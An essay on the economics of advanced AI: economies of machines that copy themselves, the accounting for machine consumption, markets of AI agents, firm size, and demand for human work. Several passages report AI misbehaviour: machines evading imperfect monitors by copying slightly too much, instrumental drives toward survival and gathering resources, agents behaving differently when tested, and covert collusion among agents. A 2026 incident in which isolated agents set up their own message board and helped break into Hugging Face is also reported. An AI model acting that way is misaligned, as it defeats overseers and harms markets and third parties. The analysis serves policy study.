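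If buyers can understand the software, the market can stop this. The price of a machine that makes too many copies can fall to zero. A firm that owns one would then lose money by running it, because nobody would pay for its copies, so the firm would leave it switched off.

If buyers can't tell the machines apart, they all sell for the same price and get the same amount of electricity, so the ones that make too many copies spread. Ely and Szentes show that in the only stable outcome, machines make only machines. In the example, 400 machines would each get a quarter of a unit of electricity and use it to make one replacement. The price of machines and of electricity would be zero, and people would consume nothing.

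Their main result is that imperfect monitoring doesn't prevent this. Suppose buyers can measure how many copies a machine has made to within 0.1, and large errors become steadily rarer as they approach that limit. A sound machine will then always read between 0.9 and 1.1, so buyers can safely scrap every copy made by a machine with a higher reading.

They would catch about one in eight of the machines that make 1.05 copies each. An average of 0.92 copies per machine would survive, so these machines would die out. But they would catch only 0.5 percent of the machines that make 1.01 copies each. An average of about 1.005 copies would survive, so these machines would spread. Halving the excess over one copy halves the advantage but cuts the chance of detection to a quarter. However precise the measurement is, machines with a small enough excess will therefore spread.

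This result is worrying, but it leaves open how long the takeover would take. In this example, the fastest-spreading machines double in number about every 140 rounds. If the errors were ten times smaller, doubling would take nearly 14,000 rounds, which might give people plenty of time to notice that consumer goods were getting scarcer.

The result also depends on how likely measurement errors of different sizes are. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would have a 5 percent chance of catching a machine that makes 1.01 copies, and such machines would die out. Ely and Szentes rule this case out by assuming that the probability of an error changes smoothly with its size, without a sudden drop at the limit.

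People in the model can also do little except set prices and turn off the power. They can't change the software, and no government inspects it. In practice, a factory could install checked software on every new machine to keep errors from passing from one generation to the next. This would be harder if AI systems trained their own successors, which is Ely and Szentes's present-day example of machines making machines.

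### Whose purposes would they be?

One objection is that production without human purposes isn't an economy. *The Robot Economy* (2018) gives the usual definition of an economy as the means by which a society satisfies human needs. By that definition, the 400 machines in the land example have no economy, though the paper adds that robots trading on their own could be considered buyers. But people would have just as little left to live on whatever we called the machines' activity.

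The objection makes more sense as a judgment about whether such an economy would be worth having. In *Ascended Economy?*, Alexander calls an economy that supplies only itself "utterly pointless", although it could be vast and efficient. It could be pointless even if everything in Korinek's model is right. It might not be pointless if the machines had experiences of their own, but the model doesn't require them to.

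Other critics say machines have only the wants people give them. *The Agent Economy* (2026) states that machines have no drive to survive or prosper and that somebody else has to specify their goals. Alexander makes a similar point about companies. The first companies had to sell to people, and later ones could sell to those companies. Every company in the chain should therefore exist to serve people in the end, unless some of them accidentally form a closed loop.

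A long chain can drift from its original purpose, though. Alexander worries about what happens if every company is slightly out of line with what the next one needs. As a rough illustration, if each of 100 links preserved 99 percent of the purpose passed to it, about 37 percent would be left at the end. His real-life example is a proposal to build floating platforms halfway between New York and London, so that traders could profit from tiny differences in how fast signals arrive. He isn't sure which human need the platforms would serve.

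An instruction can also outlast the person who gave it. Alexander imagines a philanthropist who creates an automated charity to support research in mathematics. He thinks that if the charity's goal guided only 0.1 percent of the economy, the rest would still serve people. But if the charity started with 0.1 percent of all wealth and its wealth grew at 10 percent a year while everyone else's grew at 5 percent, it would own half of everything after about 148 years. Its goal would still have come from a person, but the people alive then would never have agreed to it.

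Korinek adds an argument from AI safety research called instrumental convergence, which holds that a sufficiently intelligent system has reasons to preserve itself, improve itself and gather resources, because these help with almost any goal. If this is right, a machine can behave as if it had an inborn drive to survive even if it has none. The argument doesn't show that today's AI systems would do this without being asked.

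Other economists keep people in their models as owners. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) treats AI as "artificial labour", which does people's work but which somebody can own and accumulate like capital. In a model like this, the resources a machine uses are an investment on its owner's behalf. In Korinek's model, they could equally be the machine's own consumption. The two models might predict the same number of machines and the same amount of electricity, and differ only on whether these serve the owners or the machines themselves.

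### Is a machine's upkeep consumption or a cost?

The same disagreement affects how we measure the economy. Korinek reinterpreted the US national accounts for the second quarter of 2018, when GDP was $20.4 trillion at an annual rate. He counted the $13.9 trillion of household consumption as absorbed by people and the $3.6 trillion of investment as absorbed by machines. He treated the $3.5 trillion of government spending as shared between them. These figures add up to more than GDP because the United States imports more than it exports. He thinks the figure for machines is much too low, because most of what they use, such as a server's electricity, counts as a business cost rather than as investment.

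In the land example, GDP depends on how the machines' upkeep is counted. If the upkeep is electricity and small repairs, it counts as a cost, and GDP is 100 with 100 machines and zero with 400. If the machines wear out every year and the upkeep pays for new ones, it counts as investment, and GDP is 200 with 100 machines and 400 with 400 machines. The 400-machine economy, which supports nobody, then has twice the GDP of the 100-machine economy, which supports 100 people.

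Statisticians can correct for this by subtracting the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, which gives net domestic product. This is 100 in the first economy and zero in the second. It is a good measure of what is left for people, but subtracting the cost of replacing equipment and not the food that workers need to stay alive assumes that people are the ones who matter.

Measured growth also depends on whose purchases we look at. If the price of computing halves and the price of food stays the same, the same money buys twice as much computing for machines but no more food for people. Korinek told the Darden School that, by his estimates, the machine part of the economy had grown at double-digit rates over the previous decade while the human part had almost stagnated.

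Patel asked Trammell how GDP would count a von Neumann probe, a hypothetical spacecraft that flies to another star system and builds copies of itself from the materials there. Trammell pointed out that GDP includes only final consumption and investment. We might regard the probe as a person who owns itself and chooses between making another probe and watching a ballerina, in which case it would be spending its income on its copies. Imas said the answer depends completely on how we do the accounting.

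Trammell thought the labor share, at least as usually measured, could even be high in a world with such probes. Suppose people pay one another $10 for ballet performances while probes use $990 worth of materials to copy themselves. If nobody records the copying, GDP is $10 and the labor share could be 100 percent. But if statisticians count the new probes as investment, GDP is $1,000 and the labor share is 1 percent.

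## Would such an economy need markets that people can follow?

An economy needs a way to decide which factory gets the next ton of steel, whether it serves people or machines. Buyers can bid for the steel, or a planner can assign it. People might lose track of the process either way. Machines could keep trading in markets that no person can follow, or a few enormous organizations could plan so much of production that little would be left to trade.

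### Why there are prices, and why there are firms

Suppose a smelter and a data center share 100 units of electricity. With *x* units, the smelter makes metal worth 40√*x* dollars. With *y* units, the data center provides services worth 30√*y* dollars. The best split is 64 units for the smelter and 36 for the data center, which gives a total of $500. One more unit would then be worth $2.50 to either of them.

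A planner who knew both formulas could work this out, but in a market, as with Hayek's tin, nobody has to collect what each user knows. If electricity costs $2.50 a unit, the smelter's manager stops buying at 64 units because another would be worth less than that to her. The data center's manager stops at 36 for the same reason. If the price starts at $2, they ask for about 156 units between them, and the shortage pushes the price up.

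*El gigante y el solitario* (El Español, 2026) recounts that the economist Ronald Coase asked in 1937 why firms exist if people can buy any product or service in a market. He answered that trading has its own costs. Buyers have to find suppliers, negotiate with them and check that they deliver, so it is sometimes cheaper to organize the work inside a firm.

Suppose a carmaker can buy a windshield for $100 plus $10 of searching and haggling, or make one for $97 plus $8 of management. It makes its own, because $105 is less than $110. If AI agents cut the cost of searching and haggling to $1, buying becomes cheaper, at $101. If they also cut the cost of management to $1, making is cheaper, at $98. So we can't tell from Coase's theory whether AI will lead to more trading or bigger firms. El Español suggests that it could do both, with more people working alone and some corporations growing even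 larger.

The column cites a study of 2,596 US companies. In the two years after ChatGPT came out, dominant firms whose staff did a lot of work suited to generative AI had stock returns 39 percentage points higher than their competitors'. But these returns reflect what investors expected, and the advantage appeared only in firms that had already built up know-how or expertise in data.

### Trades too small and fast for people

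In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect that AI agents that search, negotiate and buy on a person's behalf will make it much cheaper to find a seller, strike a bargain and write a contract. They also expect new problems, such as congestion. If applying for a job takes no effort, for example, every agent may apply for every job, and employers may need agents of their own to read the applications.

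Low bargaining costs also make tiny trades worthwhile. Suppose an agent buys 1,000 pieces of data from 1,000 sellers at a tenth of a cent each, for a total of $1. If a person who earns $30 an hour spent one minute on each deal, her time would cost $500. Nobody would look at the individual deals, even if each was easy to understand.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomasev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) classifies agent economies by whether people design them or they emerge by accident, and by how easily money and shocks pass between them and the rest of the economy. On the current path, Tomasev and colleagues expect a vast agent economy to emerge by accident, with so little separating it from the human economy that a crash among agents could spread to people's savings and jobs. They would rather people designed the boundary between the two. They also suggest giving every user's agent the same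 amount of a virtual currency to bid with, so that all users start with equal bargaining power.

A boundary like this could contain a financial panic, but it couldn't separate the two economies completely. The agents' computers run on electricity that homes also need. If agents bid up the price of power, households will pay more, even if the agents use their own currency.

### When agents set the prices

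Prices can steer production toward what people want only if purchases reflect those wants. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents that misunderstand their owners may distort prices for everyone. Suppose 10,000 agents each buy coffee for a household and are typically off by one bag, some buying too much and some too little. The errors mostly cancel, and the average is off by only about a hundredth of a bag. But if all the agents run on the same model and each buys one bag too many, they will buy 10,000 extra bags, and farmers will grow coffee that nobody wants.

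Agents can also learn to keep prices high. Hadfield and Koh cite laboratory experiments and a study of German gas stations in which independent pricing algorithms charged more than they would under competition. One explanation is that the algorithms stop experimenting too soon. If an algorithm loses money the first few times it cuts a price, it may never learn that a lasting cut would be profitable. A company that sells pricing agents to competing firms might even profit from supplying ones that keep prices high.

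In bargaining, an owner can gain by sending a negotiator who is less eager for a deal than she is, and she can make an AI agent as stubborn as she likes. Suppose two firms can share $100 if they agree on how to split it. An agent that refuses anything under $60 can get at least that much from a flexible one, but if both agents insist on at least $60, there is no deal and both firms get nothing.

Hadfield and Koh also describe a kind of trust that AI agents could have but people can't. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two parties gains by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. If two AI agents can read each other's source code, their owners can program each to cooperate only with an exact copy of itself. Neither owner then gains by switching to a program that cheats, because the other agent would stop cooperating. Agents could keep bargains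 this way without a court, including price-fixing agreements that a regulator might never notice.

Most trade needs a way to hold each party responsible. People have legal identities, and firms have to register before they can use the courts, but AI agents have no comparable system. An agent could take a payment, deliver nothing and come back under another name. Hadfield and Koh suggest that governments could require every agent to have a registered owner who is responsible for what the agent does, or let agents hold assets that a court could seize. Records of past behavior would also help, if agents couldn't erase or fake them.

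Machines would need some substitute for these institutions even if they traded only with one another, but people wouldn't have to be able to read it.

### Asymmetric understanding

Financial markets already have many ways to deal with differences in what people know. A borrower may know more than her bank about whether she will repay, but both know what repaying means, so the bank can ask for records or collateral. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026), a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, warns of a deeper problem, which it calls asymmetric understanding. An AI agent that has learned from vast amounts of human writing may predict people's reactions well, even though they can't translate its way of deciding into any concepts they have.

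By Brunnermeier's definition, you understand something well enough for a given question if learning more correct details wouldn't change your answer. Doctors understood aspirin in this sense for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it works. Its effects stayed the same, so trials were enough. An AI agent can change its behavior in response to what people do, and it may act differently when it detects a test, so its past record is a weaker guide to what it will do next.

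Brunnermeier's main example comes from the board game Go. In 2016, the program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that professional commentators first took for a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, and the commentators later understood its purpose. Brunnermeier worries that AI could improve so quickly that people keep falling further behind.

Nobody understands the whole economy today, but people can rely on experts because someone can usually check an expert's work and punish serious failures. Brunnermeier calls the result societal understanding. It breaks down if there are parts of the economy that no person or institution can check.

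Prices would then become harder to interpret. Suppose there is a tin shortage in one month out of ten, and the price jumps in 90 percent of months with a shortage and 10 percent of months without one. A person who sees a jump can put the chance of a shortage at 50 percent. If AI traders, for reasons nobody can work out, raise the share of ordinary months with a jump from 10 to 40 percent, that chance drops to 20 percent, even though she can still see the price.

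Less informative prices would harm long-term investment more than everyday buying. Hayek's tin users didn't need to know why the price had gone up, because they had to pay it in any case. A company deciding whether to open a mine does need to know, because the mine will be profitable only if the price stays high for years.

Brunnermeier expects markets to become less stable as well. When a price falls sharply, traders who think it has fallen too far usually buy, but they may not dare to if they have no idea why it fell. Some people may leave the market entirely or move to one without AI traders. AI traders that coordinate without communicating could also push a price up and then sell, and no single one would be large enough to look responsible.

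He describes two processes that could widen the gap. When people use AI agents more, the companies that run the agents learn more from customers, which makes the agents better and more attractive. And when many agents interact, the market becomes more complicated, which gives people another reason to hand their decisions to an agent.

The paper explores an extreme scenario and doesn't measure how close we are to it. Brunnermeier thinks the benefits of AI in finance probably outweigh the risks. It is also unclear whether machines would understand these markets any better than people would. Brunnermeier expects AI traders to be unable to understand one another's strategies. If so, prices would mislead machines too, and a machine-only economy would invest badly. But if agents could inspect one another's code, as Hadfield and Koh suggest, they might learn more from prices while people learned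 less.

### A separate market for people

Brunnermeier's main proposal is to split financial markets into one venue for fast trading by AI and another for slow, simple orders. If the AI venue failed, people could still trade in the other. He compares this to the watertight compartments in a ship. A single market is more efficient in normal times because everyone can trade with everyone, but trouble in one part can spread to the rest.

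The second venue would also preserve human skills. People who rely on satellite navigation get worse at finding their way without it, and traders who left everything to AI might no longer be able to take over in a crisis.

A switch that turns off all AI trading would leave traders without protection against losses halfway through a transaction, and could remove most of the market's buyers and sellers at once. Brunnermeier thinks such a switch is more credible if essential trades can continue in a human venue.

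Keeping the two markets apart could be difficult, especially for physical goods. If a unit of electricity cost $50 in the human market and $80 in the machine market, anyone who could buy in the first and sell in the second would make $30 a unit. Traders would soon buy up the cheap electricity unless somebody prevented resale.

Brunnermeier also wants to make collusion harder. An exchange could collect orders for a short time and settle them all at once, at unpredictable times, so that colluding traders can't quickly identify and punish anyone who stops colluding. Regulators could require traders to use different kinds of AI. Courts could hold firms liable for collusive outcomes without proof of intent.

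He is less confident about requiring a person to approve large trades. If people have to approve too many, they will start to approve everything. And if they can't understand a trade, approving it makes somebody liable without giving anyone control.

He would also have governments block the release of any AI model until the supervisor has a more capable one. This would be demanding, because supervisors would always have to stay ahead of the companies they oversee.

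AI agents pose a particular problem for central banks, which usually work through markets. A central bank sets a short-term interest rate and explains how it will react to events. Traders then adjust long-term rates and share prices, which affect what households and firms spend. The bank also looks at those prices to learn what traders know. AI agents can study every speech a central banker has ever given, while the bank may have little idea how the agents will respond.

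Brunnermeier fears that traders could exploit this by taking on so many fragile investments that any rise in interest rates would cause a crisis. The bank would realize too late that it had to keep rates low or rescue the traders.

Brunnermeier proposes simple, strict rules, because every extra detail is something to exploit. Suppose a rule requires banks to fund 2 percent of safe assets and 20 percent of risky ones with shareholders' money. An AI system might find $1,000 of risky assets that count as safe, so the bank needs only $20 of its shareholders' money. A loss of 5 percent, or $50, would wipe out the bank. Under a flat rule of 10 percent, it would have $100 and survive. But Brunnermeier admits that blunt rules are a step backward. In this example, the flat rule would make a bank that really held safe assets raise five times as much from its shareholders.

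Central banks have sometimes been deliberately vague about whom they would rescue, to discourage reckless bets. Brunnermeier thinks AI would work out any hidden rule, so central banks could stay unpredictable only by acting truly at random within announced limits. They might also bypass traders, for example by buying long-term bonds themselves or directing credit to particular uses. The economy would then rely less on prices and more on official decisions.

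### When firms can grow without limit

Markets could also matter less if firms grew large enough to do most things internally. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a theoretical paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, examines when AI would make this possible. It distinguishes competence, which is how good workers are at tasks such as coding and writing, from coordination, which is how well they work together.

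In the paper's main example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. A firm's weaker skill holds it back, so a firm of only coders has a competence of 1.8. A firm with equal numbers of both averages 5 at each skill and has a competence of 5. A group of people can therefore outperform AI that would beat any of them working alone. Infobae's *Todos seremos jefes de agentes de IA* (2026) reports that the researchers also tested 100 people in six subjects and found that pairs with complementary strengths did 32 percent better than random pairs.

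Competence determines how much each worker produces, but it doesn't affect the best size for a firm. That depends on coordination. A larger firm can divide work more finely, but its people spend more time in meetings, lose information when they pass work on, and look after their own careers. In the example, output per worker peaks at a size of

*m* = 1.75 / (1 − *c*) − 1

where *c* is the average coordination of the firm's members:

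| Coordination, *c* | Best number of workers |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 |
| 0.95 | 34 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 0.999 | 1,749 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

The coders and writers have a coordination of 0.75, so they work best in teams of six. AI that was better than every human expert at every task, but coordinated no better than people, would still work best in small firms. If its coordination rose above 1, a larger firm would always produce more per worker. At 1.1, a very large firm could produce ten times as much with about eight times as many copies of the AI. One giant firm would then end up with almost all production in any large enough market, while smaller markets could still support human firms.

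Imas and colleagues give reasons to think AI could make firms larger. Copies of a model can pass on everything they are working on without summarizing it, and can all pursue the same goal. Hadfield and Koh add that if AI makes organizations cheaper to run, firms may also expand into many industries at once. But Imas and colleagues expect firms to shrink again as AI improves further, because fewer copies could then supply the whole market.

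Today's AI agents don't seem close to this threshold. Imas and colleagues cite tests from 2025 in which groups of AI agents failed at 41 to 87 percent of tasks, often because they misunderstood one another or lost information when passing work on. AI has improved a great deal since then, but in September 2026 the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown still attributed less than 10 percent of recent breakthroughs to agents working together.

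Agents can also coordinate to do things they shouldn't. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated set up their own message board during a test, and about 700 of them helped break into the AI platform Hugging Face.

Imas and colleagues stress that their results are not forecasts. The formula is a convenient choice, and nobody knows when or whether AI will reach a coordination of 1. In a separate summary, Imas expects AI to affect wages before it changes the structure of markets.

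### Could a planner do without prices?

The giant firm in this model still rents computing power at a market price and sells what it makes to customers, so it is not a planned economy. Planning would replace most trade only if the firm also absorbed its suppliers.

Economists have argued about that situation for a century. In 1920, Ludwig von Mises claimed that a state that owned every mine and factory couldn't plan sensibly. Nobody would buy or sell machines or raw materials, so they would have no prices, and planners couldn't tell whether copper or aluminum was cheaper for a cable. The same would apply to a company that owned every copper mine and aluminum smelter. Today's large companies avoid the problem because they can look up what other people pay.

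Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that planners could set prices themselves. They would raise the price of anything in short supply and lower the price of anything left over, as in the electricity example. In the 1960s he added that a computer could do this much faster than a market.

A faster computer wouldn't answer Hayek's objection that much local knowledge never reaches the planner. An organization of AI copies that share everything they observe might come closer to answering it, but the forum post *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* points out that computing costs money and that a model can take in only a limited amount of information at once. Even a very capable planner would have to leave many decisions to local systems, such as the one running a furnace.

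A planner would also have prices of a kind. A computer that finds the 64–36 split of electricity can also calculate that one more unit would add $2.50 in value. Economists call this a shadow price. The planner needs it to decide whether to build a generator that can supply power for $2 a unit. Imas and colleagues find that an ideal planner would choose the same outcome as the market in their model, and that each worker's wage equals her shadow price.

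So machines would have good reason to keep prices as numbers in a calculation. Whether they would also pay one another depends on whether they share the same goals. Suppose the planner gives out electricity for free, and the data center falsely claims that its work is as valuable as the smelter's. It gets 50 units instead of 36 and gains about $32, while the smelter loses about $37. If the data center had to pay $2.50 a unit, the extra 14 units would cost it $35, which is more than it would gain by lying. Copies of one AI system with a shared goal have no reason to lie, but machines with different owners or goals do, and they would probably use real payments.

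Machines may have less to gain from trade than people do. *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* notes that the leading AI models are good at nearly all the same things, so few of them are specialists. But identical models could still run different mines and have different metals to sell.

Some evidence suggests that payments can help even when AI agents work on the same problem. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes a system in which agents bid for the chance to act, earn or lose virtual money depending on what they contribute, and gradually specialize. The developers have tried the system on mathematics, finance and computer hardware design. They chose the market rules, so this doesn't show that agents would invent prices on their own.

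### Is it worth slowing markets down?

These arguments don't depend on people being able to follow the prices. Machines could trade in code or calculate shadow prices that no person sees, and production could continue. People would want markets they can follow for their own protection. They can't dispute a contract they don't understand, and they are unlikely to notice that sellers are colluding if they don't know what a fair price would be. They might also not notice that factories were making less and less of what people wanted.

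How much a market must slow down for people to follow it depends on how much they need to see. If a person had to understand every trade, the market could go no faster than she could read. But Hayek's tin users needed only a price for a standard product and someone to complain to if it didn't arrive. AI agents could make a million trades a second and still publish an average price every hour, use standard contracts and name a responsible owner. These measures would slow trading very little, and they would help people notice a sudden jump in prices, though perhaps not explain it.

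Whether a fallback market is worth its cost depends on how often it is needed. Suppose splitting a market in two to create a fallback reduces output by 1 percent every year, and a crash would cost 30 percent of a year's output without the fallback and 15 percent with it. If the chance of a crash is 5 percent a year, the fallback saves an average of 0.75 percent of output a year, which is less than it costs. If the chance is 10 percent, it saves 1.5 percent and is worth having. Nobody knows the probability for markets full of AI agents. A country might also hesitate to accept the cost if its rivals didn't.

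People with little to spend have little influence over a market, even if they understand it perfectly. If households made only 1 percent of all purchases, they could follow the price of electricity and understand exactly why it had risen, but data centers could still outbid them for it.

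## Would people still find work with one another?

Households might be outbid for electricity and still have plenty to sell to one another. A concertgoer may want a human pianist even if a robot plays every note as well. A person who does a job worse than a machine may still get the work if the machine can be put to more valuable use. These are the two strongest reasons to expect people to keep earning wages, though neither means that machines would need people.

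### Paying for a person

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas places human-intrinsic goods such as live concerts in a much larger "relational sector", which includes teaching, nursing, therapy, child care and hospitality. His opening example is Starbucks. Machines could make its coffee, and the company had been automating more and more of the work, but it decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive said handwritten notes on cups and better seats had led more customers to stay.

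Imas gave Patel the example of a doctor. AI might take over the paperwork and everything else except telling the patient what is wrong. If patients would pay more to hear it from a person, Imas would still count the job as relational.

Today's prices make it hard to tell how much of this work would survive. Suppose a patient pays $100 to see a doctor. If a machine could do everything just as well as the doctor for $2, and she would pay $5 extra for a person, the doctor could charge her no more than $7. The other $93 she pays today isn't for having a person. Imas told Patel that economists don't have the data to say which jobs are relational. They would have to ask people what they would pay for the same service with and without a person in each part of it.

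### When machine-made goods are plentiful

In his Forethought essay, Trammell shows how even a mild taste for human services could keep wages high. He measures a person's wellbeing, *u*, like this:

*u* = 10(1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*))

Here *K* is the amount of machine-made goods she consumes, *L* is the amount of human services, and e is about 2.718. Machine-made goods can bring her close to 10 points of wellbeing and human services can add no more than 1, so she could live very well without the services.

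But prices depend on how much the next unit of something is worth, and this falls as people get more of it. The next unit of machine-made goods adds wellbeing at a rate of 10e^(−*K*), and the next unit of human services at a rate of e^(−*L*). Machines can multiply, but there is only so much human work per person, so suppose *L* stays at 1:

| Machine-made goods, *K* | Value of another unit of *K* | Value of another unit of *L* | Labor share |
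|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 0.37 | 99% |

When *K* is 10, people have ten times as many machine-made goods as when *K* is 1, but one more of these goods is worth almost nothing to them. They spend nearly all their income on human services, although these are no better than when *K* is 1.

Human services are also a luxury in this example. When *K* is 5, a person with less than 38 percent of the average budget buys none. Someone with an average budget spends about half of it on them, and a very rich person about five sixths. Demand for human work therefore depends on who has the money. If a small group received most of the income, everyone else would compete to serve a few customers, who each have only 24 hours a day in which to use those services. Imas says his argument works best for rich countries, where rising incomes can pay for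 the change. He is more worried about countries that rely on producing standard goods for richer ones.

### Do people prefer what people make?

Imas and Graelin Mandel tested this taste with art prints. They asked people to bid real money for a physical print, and told different bidders different things about AI's part in making it and the number of copies. Imas reports that being the only copy raised the value of human-made work by 44 percent, but that of AI-generated work by only 21 percent. He thinks buyers see AI art as something that can always be reproduced, however few copies exist.

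He described the result more strongly to Patel, saying that it made no difference for AI art whether there was 1 copy or 500. In both accounts, AI art gained less from being unique than human art did. But art is a favorable case for human work because buyers often care who the artist was. The experiment doesn't show whether people would pay extra for a human accountant.

The idea grew out of earlier work on exclusivity. Imas and Madarász (2024), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, found that people will pay more for a good when more other people are barred from getting it. In one experiment, the amount people would pay roughly doubled when they learned that a random group would be excluded. The participants were anonymous, so they weren't showing off. This fits Imas's view that status can keep people spending after they have had enough of everything else. However, sellers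 can also exclude people from machine-made goods, for instance by making only a limited number of a new robot.

Other experiments find that people mark down work when they think AI made it. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* covers 16 experiments on creative writing with 27,491 participants. People rated a text lower if they believed AI had written or helped write it, and several attempts to reduce this effect failed. Columbia Business School describes a study of 28 images, half of them made by AI in the style of artists such as Gauguin and Warhol. Participants generally couldn't tell which were which, but they valued art less when it was labeled as AI-made. They also valued human art more when they saw it beside AI art.

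So the advantage depends on buyers knowing who made what. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen (2026) analyzed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was by a person or AI. They tended to believe that their favorite was human-made, whether or not it was. Even among those most hostile to AI art, 47 percent had an AI-generated favorite. If buyers can't tell the difference, a dishonest seller can charge the price of human work for machine work, and human artists will need a way to prove that they made their work.

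*Creative destruction* (2026) found no preference for human work. In its experimental market, people and AI designed games, and buyers were willing to pay 6.8 cents more for the AI games when they didn't know who had made them. When they did know, they were still willing to pay 6.0 cents more, and the 0.8-cent drop could easily be due to chance. Buyers also knew how much effort had gone into the games, which usually makes people value human work more.

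These results can all be right. People may care who wrote a poem because they read it as one person speaking to another, but may care only whether a game is fun. If so, the preference for human work would protect some jobs much better than others. That preference could also weaken among people who grow up with AI, and a few years of experiments can't rule that out.

### Why the labor share might fall anyway

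Trammell himself expects wages to shrink toward zero as a share of income. In the table above, machines keep making more of the same things until people want no more of them, but machines could also invent new things.

In his Forethought essay, he imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000. She might have predicted that people would eventually have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted, and spend the rest of their income on singers. A thousand years later, people spend almost nothing on singers, because they can buy cars and smartphones instead.

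To allow for new goods, Trammell changes the first part of his formula:

*u* = *N*(1 − e^(−*K*/*N*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*))

*N* is the most wellbeing that machine-made goods can provide, and new inventions raise it. If *K* and *N* are both 10 and *L* is 1, the labor share is 9 percent. If *K* rises to 100 while *N* stays at 10, the labor share rises to 99 percent. But if inventions raise *N* to 100 as well, it drops to 1 percent. The forecast therefore depends on whether new products are invented as fast as factories can make the old ones.

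The same thing happened to Coca-Cola. Its original drink fell from more than half of US soda sales in 1940 to less than a fifth today, even though no other company could sell it. Over that time, the supply of soda per person grew enormously. If all the extra soda had been 7Up, people would have tired of it and paid more and more for a Coke, but rival companies invented other drinks. Trammell suspects that being human is a similarly weak advantage, though he grants that no invention may ever be as exciting to watch as Lionel Messi.

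Some machine-made goods might stay valuable even in huge quantities because people use them to compete. If one country doubles its stock of drones, its rival may want to do the same. When the larger force nearly always wins, another drone doesn't lose value as stockpiles grow, and military spending can take up a growing share of income. Marketing and cybersecurity could work the same way. Lawsuits may be different, because beyond some point another hour of legal work hardly affects the verdict.

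People might also be slow to tire of some things, such as extra years of life. Utilitarians who want to create as many happy beings as possible might never have enough. Suppose everyone wanted this, and each unit of capital spent on it added 0.1 points to their wellbeing, no matter how much they had already spent. In the original formula, the labor share would then be 27 percent instead of 99 at a *K* of 10, and under 4 percent at a *K* of 100. One very rich person with this wish could have much the same effect.

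Finally, human services take up the customer's time. Trammell would pay not to watch most movies, because he has better ways to spend two hours. If machines offered far better entertainment, people might not go to a human concert even if it were free. He gives another formula for this:

*u* = (1 − *L*) × *N*(1 − e^(−*K*)) + *L*

Here *L* is the fraction of her time that a person spends on human services, and *N* is the quality of what machines offer. If machine-made goods are plentiful, *L* depends on whether *N* is above or below 1. She spends all her time on human services when *N* is 0.5 and none when *N* is 2, in which case wages can fall to zero. Real people would probably mix the two, because even the best entertainment gets dull. This argument applies less to care that people need anyway, such as nursing.

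Imas thinks the labor share may shrink and still be substantial. He points to what happened when machines transformed farming. About 40 percent of American workers were farmers in 1900, and fewer than 2 percent are today. Food became cheap, and because people could eat only so much, they spent the money they saved on other things. He cites research that attributes more than three quarters of such shifts between industries to rising incomes, and less than a quarter to changes in relative prices. The richest fifth of American households now spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the gap is much wider for restaurants, entertainment and education.

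Trammell replied in a comment that the rich probably spent more than the poor on human services in the Dark Ages too. People have since become hundreds of times richer, but they spend almost nothing on performers because they have so many other things to buy. We therefore can't predict what ordinary people will buy in the future from what billionaires buy today.

Much of this disagreement is about which jobs to count. Trammell puts wages in arts, entertainment and recreation at less than 0.6 percent of US GDP, but that figure leaves out every teacher and nurse. The industries Imas has in mind employ nearly 50 million Americans, though customers might gladly leave a lot of that work to a machine.

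Both also cite the economist Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer households spend a larger fraction of their budgets on labor-intensive goods. The US labor share fell anyway as people found new uses for capital. This is better evidence for Trammell's forecast than for a rising labor share, but it doesn't show that the share must fall to zero.

### Comparative advantage

People could also find work that has nothing to do with a taste for human company. Suppose an AI system and a person can both repair software and teach, and that customers don't care who does either:

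| | Repairs per hour | Lessons per hour |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 100 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 1 |

The AI system is better at both teaching and repairs, but it gives up 10 repairs for every lesson it teaches. The person gives up only one, so she has a comparative advantage in teaching. If she trades a lesson for 5 repairs, she gets five times as many repairs as she could have done herself in that time, and the AI system's owner gives up 5 repairs for the lesson instead of 10.

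Suppose a teacher takes an hour to give a lesson that an AI system could give in six minutes. Nobody will pay her more for that hour than they would pay for six minutes of the AI system's time. If the AI system costs $200 an hour, she can earn up to $20 an hour, but if it costs $1 an hour, she can earn at most 10 cents. She still has a comparative advantage at that wage, but she can't live on 10 cents an hour.

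Trammell thinks that in the simplest models, machines that can do everything would raise wages. He compares people to Italians, who earn more than they would if they were the only people in the world. The argument holds as long as machines are not better than people at everything by the same proportion, and people can still get the land, energy and tools they work with.

### Could wages fall below what people need to live?

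Barnett (2025) argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that AGI could push wages below what workers need to survive. He guesses that the chance of this is about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. His claim is only about wages, since people might live well on dividends, welfare payments or charity.

His argument starts from a Cobb-Douglas production function with land, *W*, as a third input. With numbers chosen for illustration, it could look like this:

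*Y* = *A* × *L*^0.6 × *K*^0.35 × *W*^0.05

If AI can do any job, running more of it is like adding workers, so it belongs in *L*, while *K* is ordinary equipment such as factories and railroads. Suppose a worker earns $100 a day, and that land and technology don't change:

| What grows a thousandfold | Her daily wage afterward |
|---|---|
| Equipment only | $1,122 |
| Workers only, because of AI | $6 |
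| Both | $71 |

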